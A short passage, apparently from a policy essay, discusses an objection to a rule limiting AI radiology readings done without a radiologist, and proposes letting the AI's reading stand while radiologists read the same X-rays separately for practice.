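Another version of the objection concerns tasks that people can do but do much worse than AI. In radiology, the rule limits only what the AI does alone, so patients whose X-rays go back to a radiologist still benefit from the software. But if radiologists working with AI were less accurate than the AI alone, X-rays above the limit would get less accurate readings. The regulator could then let the AI's reading stand and have radiologists read the same X-rays separately as practice. Patients would get the more accurate reading, and the hospital would pay for the radiologists' time.
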